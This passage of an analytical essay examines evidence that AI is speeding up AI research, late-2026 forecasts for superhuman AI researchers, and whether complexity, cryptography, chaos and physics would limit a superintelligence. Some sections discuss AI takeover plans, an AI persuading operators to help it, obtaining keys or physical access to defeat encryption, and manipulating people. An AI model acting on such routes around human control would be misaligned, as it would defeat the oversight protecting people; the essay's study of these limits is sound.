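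Outsiders can't check that guess. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. The scores also come from well-specified tasks, and AI can't yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

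If the estimates are right, AI must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in three steps:

1. Training compute and better algorithms both contribute to progress. If compute grows no faster than before, doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra uses 2 to 3, to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and how much of it comes from AI.
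2. Better algorithms come from both labour and experiments. If the two are equally important, labour has to rise by the square of that speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labour has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. After several months, the figure may be about 10.

Genewein and colleagues' growth figures support the first step. Algorithms account for 45 percent of growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale, so if other contributions stay the same, doubling total growth means raising the algorithmic contribution from 45 to 145, a factor of 3.2. The second step uses the Cobb–Douglas function with α = 0.5. But under the same assumption, progress on a fixed stock of chips accelerates only if r is above 2. The more strongly experiments limit research, the more AI must already have sped up researchers, and the harder it is for progress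 to keep accelerating.

Anthropic's staff estimate that internal models speed them up about 12 times, close to Cotra's estimate of 10. Such self-reports may be too high. An Anthropic survey in April found an average reported speedup of 4 times for coding. In August the AI Futures Project compared that figure with a METR study that measured only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought its own figures were too low. Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, used Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If each line is as useful as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree, and the assumption about usefulness is doubtful because AI makes it easy to write more code than a job needs.

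The speed-up surprised people who follow the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. If AI accounts for 80 percent of an acceleration of 1.9, its contribution is a factor of about 1.7, well above that range. Applying the same share to METR's lower figure of 1.4 gives 1.3, at the top of Greenblatt's range.

### What the result implies about the feedback

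Davidson divides the feedback into three stages. A more capable AI provides more research labour, more labour produces more research effort, and more effort makes the next AI more capable. In the model above, let labour grow like I^m and effort like labour to the power α, where I now stands for the AI's capability. Progress accelerates if

m · α · r > 1

Davidson thinks METR's findings are most informative about m. Anthropic's index rose by about two years' worth of normal progress in one year, and AI labour seems to have grown much more than he had expected from such a rise.

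They are weaker evidence about α. Research sped up without faster growth in training compute, which is evidence against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps. But a doubling is also consistent with compute capping the speed-up at six times the old pace. METR saw no significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

The estimate of r depends on how one explains the acceleration. If AI supplied far more labour, a modest r is enough to account for it. If AI contributed little, the acceleration suggests a higher r, unless hiring or experiment compute also grew faster. Overall, Davidson thinks an explosion has become more likely, but says it "could still go either way".

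### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project reacted more strongly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will arrive, roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. All of them now expect this in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast, a 50 percent chance that it would arrive before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

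Their biggest single reason is METR's report, from which they derive an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7. They compare several ways of projecting the date.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Linear extrapolation of "research taste", the skill of choosing what to investigate | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the speed-up gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
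| Extrapolation of how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Exponential extrapolation of the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several methods use the same METR estimate or Anthropic's own figures. The February date also moves later if the model has to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, because that implies slower growth since May. But most of the simple methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, and including it would make the dates earlier.

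The date for a superhuman researcher depends much less on r than what happens afterwards, because the simple methods for forecasting that date just extend recent trends. The forecasters also include a toy model by Davidson that gives superintelligence in around a year, but only assuming a software singularity occurs.

The August update contains a simpler model that shows how much such dates depend on the estimate of the present speed-up from AI. The model estimates when there will be an "Automated Coder", an AI so good that a company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. It assumes that the speed-up in coding, minus 1, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central guesses were a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required speed-up of 20. The excess over 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives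 May 2028. Starting from the staff survey's figure of 4 gives September 2027, and starting from METR's lowest figure of 1.04 gives April 2030.

The group's forecasts have changed a lot within a year. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update barely changed the forecasts, but the November update changed them sharply. Less than three months before the November update, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 by November below 4 percent. Lifland and colleagues list possible reasons for the miss but reach no firm conclusion. Because the model had been too cautious, the miss is no reason to expect slower progress, but it does justify wide margins around the new dates.

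### How much the data constrain r

*The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears* (Hertling, 2014), written after Naam's posts, compares the question to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations by multiplying factors whose values nobody knows precisely. The product m·α·r is uncertain for the same reason. If m is 1, α is between 0.5 and 1 and r is between 0.8 and 1.4, the product can be anything from 0.4 to 1.4. Even these ranges, which are narrow by the standards of this debate, allow both a fizzle and an explosion.

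The models are more useful for checking arguments. They refute Naam's claim that almost any non-linear difficulty prevents a runaway, since progress accelerates for every p below 1. They also refute the opposite claim, that an AI able to improve itself must improve faster and faster.

Automation can make progress much faster than before even if that progress then gradually slows down. Suppose automation speeds up AI research eightfold at first, the midpoint of Davidson and Houlden's range, in a field where efficiency has been tripling every year. At the earlier pace, a thousandfold improvement in algorithms would take just over six years. If progress then follows the basic model, without a compute bottleneck, the same improvement takes about six months when r is 1.2 and progress accelerates, and about two years when r is 0.8 and progress slows down. Over this range, the size of the initial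 jump matters as much as r, and it may be easier to measure.

Measuring r requires a longer record than anyone has. Each doubling takes 11 percent less time than the last if r is 1.2, and 19 percent more if r is 0.8. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in METR's estimate of the speed-up, which has a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. One year of faster progress is too short a record to distinguish steady acceleration from a single jump. Epoch AI had the same difficulty when it tested whether straight lines or hyperbolic curves better predicted scores left out of the fit, because reasoning models had arrived partway through the period.

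To estimate r properly, researchers would need several years of data from one company, with AI labour, experiment compute and algorithmic progress measured separately. Anthropic gave METR some of this information but redacted some details, including its estimates of algorithmic progress.

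## Whether hard problems would keep a superintelligence weak

However fast AI research goes, the systems it produces will still face problems whose required computation grows exponentially with size. Some writers conclude that even a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people in almost every field, could do only slightly more than people can.

### The argument and who has made it

Gwern Branwen reconstructs the argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI* in order to reject it. In outline:

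1. Most important tasks are NP-hard or harder.
2. Anyone can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
4. Solving slightly larger ones brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards have only small effects, even in the long run.

The conclusion also assumes that many AIs together have little effect if each one does.

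The people who have argued this way mostly defend only some of the steps. Ramez Naam used exponential costs to argue that self-improvement would fade. The computer scientist Toby Walsh made a similar point in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), writing that even exponential improvements in performance are "no match for computational complexity". But he expected AI to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years and argued only against runaway growth.

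In Scientific American's *What the History of Math Can Teach Us about the Future of AI*, Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, applied the idea to jobs. NASA once employed people to do arithmetic by hand, and it now employs far more programmers and mathematicians than it ever had human calculators. Myhrvold reasoned that because some problems will always be hard for computers, people who can expand the range of problems computers can solve need not fear for their jobs.

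But a problem that is hard for computers isn't therefore easier for people. Aaronson stresses in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that theorists generally call a problem intractable when all experience suggests it is at least as hard for humans. Myhrvold had in mind the work of finding better algorithms, and in 2026 AI did that too, for problems including matrix multiplication and 3-SAT. Intellectual Ventures' *IV CEO Nathan Myhrvold Shares AI Insights* (2025) reports that Myhrvold considered the latest advances unforeseen but thought human-level AI still needed "three to five miracles".

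### Whether important tasks are hard

Many NP-hard problems are easy at the sizes people meet in daily life. The blog post *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI* lists everyday examples, such as packing a suitcase, seating wedding guests and scheduling exams. In another, someone has eight errands around town and wants to know whether a shorter route exists. The post says that finding out takes exponential time, but eight errands have only 40,320 possible orders, and a computer can check them all in about a millisecond.

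For larger instances, NP-hardness rules out a fast method only if the method has to be exact and work on every instance. An agent can often give up one of these requirements, for example by accepting an approximate answer, as with the tour of 1.9 million cities. Readers of the blog post made the same point about packing suitcases, saying that an AI can use a standard optimisation program and that a slightly imperfect packing is good enough.

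An agent can also specialise. Even the best method for sorting a million exam marks by comparing pairs needs about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. If every mark is a whole number from 0 to 100, a program can instead go through the list once, keeping a count of each of the 101 possible marks.

Random choices can also help. If a test for prime numbers wrongly accepts a composite number at most a quarter of the time, 50 independent repetitions reduce the risk of error to less than one in 10³⁰. But most theorists expect that randomness never turns an exponential cost into a polynomial one.

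Changing the problem is often the most useful option. Branwen's examples include warehouse robots, which navigate worse than people but do well once someone puts lines or barcodes on the floor. A delivery company that can't find the best schedule for its vans might buy another van.

Walsh anticipated part of this reply. He accepted that AI uses heuristics for problems that are intractable in the worst case, but argued that heuristics have limits too, and that even a superhuman intelligence will be unable to solve some classes of problem approximately. Theorems on hardness of approximation support his argument, although they also concern worst cases. Replacing a hard problem with an easier one works only if the easier one serves the same purpose. Anyone defending the claim that important tasks are hard would have to name a task and show that the instances people care about are hard and that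 no easier substitute would do.

### How far ahead the best agent can get

If two agents both use an algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps to solve a problem of size n, having a thousand times more compute lets one of them solve problems only about 10 units larger. In this case, the argument is right that the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems.

Branwen replies that careful programming and specialised chips can speed up a calculation by several orders of magnitude, and that a powerful agent can also acquire more hardware. This reply is good for polynomial algorithms but weak for exponential ones, where extra speed only slightly increases the size of problem that can be solved.

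A better reply is that the agents may use different algorithms. With 10¹⁸ steps, an algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps can solve problems up to about size n = 60, while one that takes 1.1ⁿ steps can reach about n = 435. Both take exponential time, so we can't tell from the complexity class which agent is ahead or by how much.

The argument also assumes that people are already close to the best possible performance. In a passage Branwen quotes, Aaronson points out that P ≠ NP would plausibly limit brains as well as computers. To defeat people, machines would only need heuristics that are imperfect but better than the ones evolution gave us, not an efficient way to solve NP-complete problems.

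A program can beat every human Go player without being able to work out the exact result of a randomly chosen position. A complexity theorist who discussed the essay online thought that a quantum computer the size of the galaxy might not be able to work out such a result. Myhrvold named chess and Go as AI's most impressive successes, although both are hard in the sense his argument relies on.

### What a small advantage is worth

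A small lead can still matter if an agent can use it many times. Suppose two companies compete for contracts, and the one with slightly better planning software has a 51% chance of winning each one, independently of the others.

| Number of contracts | Chance that the better company wins more than half |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51% |
| 101 | 58% |
| 1,001 | 74% |
| 10,001 | 98% |

Over n contracts, the better company can expect to win 0.02n more than its rival, while luck typically shifts the difference by about √n. After 100 contracts the expected lead is 2 and the effect of luck is about 10. After 10,000 the expected lead is 200 and the effect of luck is about 100.

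But the better company still gets only about 51 percent of the business. Being almost certain to win is valuable if the winner takes the whole market or can reinvest its gains. If two companies start at the same size and one grows by 7 percent a year and the other by 6, the first is 1.6 times as large as the second after 50 years and 6.5 times as large after 200. The number of rounds matters as much as the size of the edge, and software that acts faster than people may get through many more rounds in the same time.

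Small advantages can also multiply within one project. If a scientist's output is the product of eight factors, such as skill, motivation and the choice of problem, then a 10 percent improvement in each factor more than doubles the output.

These calculations assume that the edge lasts and that rounds are independent. If the rival buys the same software, the edge disappears. If all 10,001 contracts depend on one forecast of the oil price, they amount to a single round. Small rewards therefore stay small in some settings but not in others, and complexity theory does not help distinguish them.

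Branwen also compares animals by their number of neurons. A mouse has about 71 million, 284 times as many as a fly, but few people would call it 284 times as intelligent. A cat has 760 million and a human 86 billion. Each extra neuron seems to have added less than the one before, yet humans have transformed the planet, so diminishing returns don't rule out enormous consequences. The comparison doesn't show that more neurons are enough, though, since elephants have three times as many as people.

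Extra computing power can also run more agents. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if effective compute grew tenfold a year for a decade, developers could run more copies of each of today's running AI systems than there are people on Earth. Ten billion copies working together on a problem that takes 2ⁿ steps could handle an n only 33 larger than one copy could. But if the work divided into separate jobs, they could do ten billion of them at once.

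### Where complexity is a good guide

Some readers think Branwen's essay dismisses complexity theory too quickly. One commenter argued that low complexity is strong evidence that a task is easy, as with sorting, and high complexity that it is hard, as with simulating quantum systems on ordinary computers. This commenter thought the best guide to difficulty was the average amount of computation needed for a good approximation. Another commenter found complexity classes useful for rejecting designs, such as an AI that relies on exact reasoning in large networks of probabilities, which they said would fail however much compute it had. They were replying to someone who had claimed that complexity classes give almost no evidence about what an AI can do, and who later withdrew the claim.

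These commenters are right that a problem's complexity class is evidence of how hard it is to solve, but it can mislead in both directions. SAT solvers often do far better than NP-completeness would suggest, while a polynomial-time algorithm can still take too long to be practical. A computational physicist gives the example of an accurate method for simulating electrons in a material, which takes about n⁴ steps for n electrons. If 100 electrons take 100 minutes, 1,000 take about two years and 10,000 take about 19,000 years.

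The physicist concluded that an AI's plan to take over the world would fail if even one of its steps was infeasible to compute. *10 quick takes about AGI* replies that hardness results concern methods that work on every instance of a problem, whereas a plan involves particular instances, and the AI may be able to exploit some regularity in those or avoid them. Its author adds in the comments that an AI could also run experiments, so it wouldn't have to get everything right by calculation the first time. These points are a good answer to the claim that complexity theory rules such plans out, though they don't show that any given plan is feasible.

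Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an essay by someone who helped start the AI laboratory FAIR, argues that complexity theory is the better basis for the debate. It says that computer science precisely defines hard problems but not intelligence, so claims about superintelligence rest on intuition. The essay proposes using hard problems as barriers around AI, as cryptographers already use them against human attackers.

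In practice, hardness is better defined than intelligence, even though the Legg-Hutter score formally defines intelligence. But hardness is a property of problems, so it can't rank two agents that both fall short of a perfect solution. The theory of hardness is also less settled than the essay suggests. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which many sharper claims relied, was refuted in 2026, although NP-hardness survived.

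In the comments on *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard*, its author ended up close to Branwen's position, saying that complexity provides a "soft limit in some circumstances".

### Cryptography

Cryptography is probably the best candidate for a limit on what a superintelligence could do. Its designers try to avoid structure that an attacker could exploit, and they want nearly every randomly chosen key to be hard to find, whereas NP-hardness guarantees only that some instances of a problem are hard.

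A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible values. A machine that tried 10¹⁸ keys per second would need about 10 trillion years to try them all. A thousand times more compute would help as much as shortening the key by 10 bits, and the defender can add 10 bits with almost no extra computation. A large quantum computer could in principle reduce the number of trials to about its square root, which the defender can offset by doubling the key's length.

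This calculation assumes that nobody finds a better attack than trying every key. No widely used cipher has been proved safe from such an attack, and P ≠ NP wouldn't be enough to prove one safe. In 1977 the inventors of the RSA cipher published a 129-digit number as a challenge, and estimates of the time needed to factor it ran to quadrillions of years. A team factored it in 1994, mainly because of better algorithms.

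The one-time pad is a cipher that no amount of compute can break. It combines the message with a random key of the same length, which the sender and receiver use only once. Every possible message of that length corresponds to some key, so an attacker who tries every key learns nothing about which message is real. But the two sides must first exchange a key as long as all the messages they want to send.

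Even unbreakable ciphers don't guarantee secrecy, because an attacker can often get the information without breaking them. The US National Security Agency rarely needed to break the ciphers themselves. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that it intercepted computers in the post to install hardware bugs, tapped private cables between data centres and stole keys. *10 quick takes about AGI* applies this to AI. It accepts that a superintelligence couldn't break some ciphers but doubts that this would limit what it could achieve.

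Hard computational problems can still limit a superintelligence in some cases. Suppose two people use simple devices that can only encrypt and send text. If the cipher is secure and the devices have no other faults, an AI that wants to read their messages needs physical access to a device or help from one of the users. People can guard a room more easily than they can outthink a superintelligence. Similarly, if a machine accepts only commands signed with a secret key, an AI must obtain that key to control it. But most of what people want to prevent, such as an AI persuading its operators to help it, doesn't require the AI to obtain a key or anything like one.

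### Chaotic systems

Chaotic systems are hard to predict for a different reason. A small uncertainty about the present grows exponentially, so the forecast eventually fails even if the computer makes no mistakes. Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that this limits what any intelligence can predict.

Heninger (2023) worked through the example of pinball, in which uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. After 12 bounces, it has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. An initial uncertainty the size of an atom, about a ten-millionth of a millimetre, would then be about 2.4 centimetres, roughly the size of the disks.

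If the uncertainty starts at e and grows by a factor g per bounce, it reaches a size E after

log(E/e) / log(g)

bounces. Measuring the starting position a thousand times more precisely therefore allows a prediction only about four bounces further ahead. Returns to precision are logarithmic, like returns to compute for an exponential algorithm. Once measurement is the limiting factor, extra compute brings nothing at all.

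Limited computing power can prevent prediction even when measurement is perfect. *Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization* describes systems whose future can be predicted only by simulating every step. A computer can forecast such a system only if it runs the simulation faster than the system develops.

These limits are hard to locate exactly. Heninger and Johnson write that weather simulations become worse than historical averages after about 10 days, and meteorologists have long put the limit for detailed forecasts at around two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged these estimates using GraphCast, an AI weather model. They adjusted the initial description of the atmosphere to make forecasts throughout 2020 as accurate as possible. This cut the average error at 10 days by 86 percent, and the forecasts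 remained useful beyond 30 days.

Nobody yet knows how to find such starting conditions in time for a real forecast. When Vonich and Hakim used the same starting conditions in another model, Pangu-Weather, the error fell by at most 21 percent, so part of the improvement came from compensating for GraphCast's faults. The result shows that two weeks is not a firm limit on forecasts, but it doesn't show how much of the extra range a superintelligence could use.

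*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that the argument from chaos would also imply that people can't carry out plans, yet they do so in the same chaotic world. Showing that a superintelligence would do no better would require showing that people have already found nearly all the regularities worth finding, which scientists clearly don't believe.

An agent can also control a system it can't predict. A double pendulum, two rods joined end to end, swings chaotically, but rapid vibration can hold it upright. Or the agent can choose plans that don't depend on the prediction, as a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* expects a capable planner to do. For example, a farmer who can't forecast next month's rain can still install irrigation. A reader of *You can't predict a game of pinball* calls avoiding unpredictable situations a form of control.

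Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which would make it harder for an AI to manipulate people precisely over long periods. That seems plausible, but less precise manipulation may be enough. An advertiser can predict customers' average response and adjust the campaign as results come in, without knowing what any one customer will do.

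### Physical limits

Physics also limits the total amount of compute. Landauer's principle states that erasing one bit of information releases at least

k·T·ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule pays for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures. The principle applies only to operations that destroy information. Reversible computers, which could run every step backwards, might in principle use less energy, but nobody has built a practical one.

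Present chip technology will probably stop improving well short of Landauer's limit. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that it can become about 200 times more efficient than in 2023. Transistors need more than the minimum energy to work reliably, each operation switches many of them, and much of the energy goes into moving data along wires. Sending one bit across a chip takes about four times as much energy as a 16-bit arithmetic operation. At the recent pace of one doubling every 2.7 years, a 200-fold gain would take about 21 years.

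Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) roughly estimates how far effective compute could grow if new technology approached Landauer's limit.

| Source of growth | Tenfold increases left | Doublings left |
|---|---|---|
| Better chips | 6 | 20 |
| More chips, using solar power on Earth | 5 | 17 |
| More chips, using the Sun's whole output | 14 | 47 |
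| Better software | 12 | 40 |
| All three, using solar power on Earth | 23 | 76 |
| All three, using the Sun's whole output | 32 | 106 |

The software figure is the least certain, because it comes from a comparison with how efficiently people learn. The estimates date from March 2025, and at tenfold growth a year, almost two of the tenfold increases would already have happened. The rest of the Earth-based total would take about 21 more years at that pace, though growth would probably slow long before then.

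Better training software doesn't speed up a fixed algorithm for an exact problem, so only hardware gains apply. Better chips and the Sun's whole output would together provide 10²⁰ times more compute. If each extra unit of problem size doubles the computation needed, that increase adds about 66 units, enough to go from solving a routing problem with 100 cities to one with 166. For an algorithm that takes n² steps, the same increase would allow problems ten billion times larger.

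Bremermann's limit is the maximum speed at which matter can process information, and it follows from quantum mechanics and the equivalence of mass and energy. For one kilogram, it is c²/h, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second, where c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant. A leading AI chip of 2023 did about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so a one-kilogram computer could in principle become roughly 10³⁵ times faster, or about 117 doublings. Reaching this limit would require all the computer's mass to serve as energy for the calculation, so other limits, such as heat, would apply much sooner.

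*Universal Limits on Computation* extends this reasoning to the whole future of an expanding universe and finds that Moore's law, the trend of computing power doubling every 18 months to two years, can't continue for more than 600 years. That allows 300 to 400 doublings, so an algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps on an input of size n could handle inputs at most about 400 units larger.

Actual progress may stop long before it reaches the ultimate physical limits. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* calls Moore's law "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature". Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, reviews limits that engineers got around, but warns that difficulties with new technologies may be signs of limits nobody has identified yet.

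Genewein and colleagues list these physical limits alongside complexity theory, the time real experiments take, the difficulty of rearranging matter, and imperfect observation. They conclude that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. But they say the limits don't make it easy to predict whether it could achieve a particular goal, such as curing ageing, simulating a whole human brain or restoring the pre-industrial climate.

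When we can't tell whether physical limits rule out a task, it is usually because we don't know how much computation the task needs. Nobody knows how many operations the best method for curing ageing would take, for example, so we can't use Landauer's principle to work out whether there is enough energy for it. We do know the number for trying every 256-bit key. Even if an ordinary, irreversible computer at room temperature erased only one bit per key, the search would take about 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules, nearly three trillion times the energy the Sun will emit in ten billion years.
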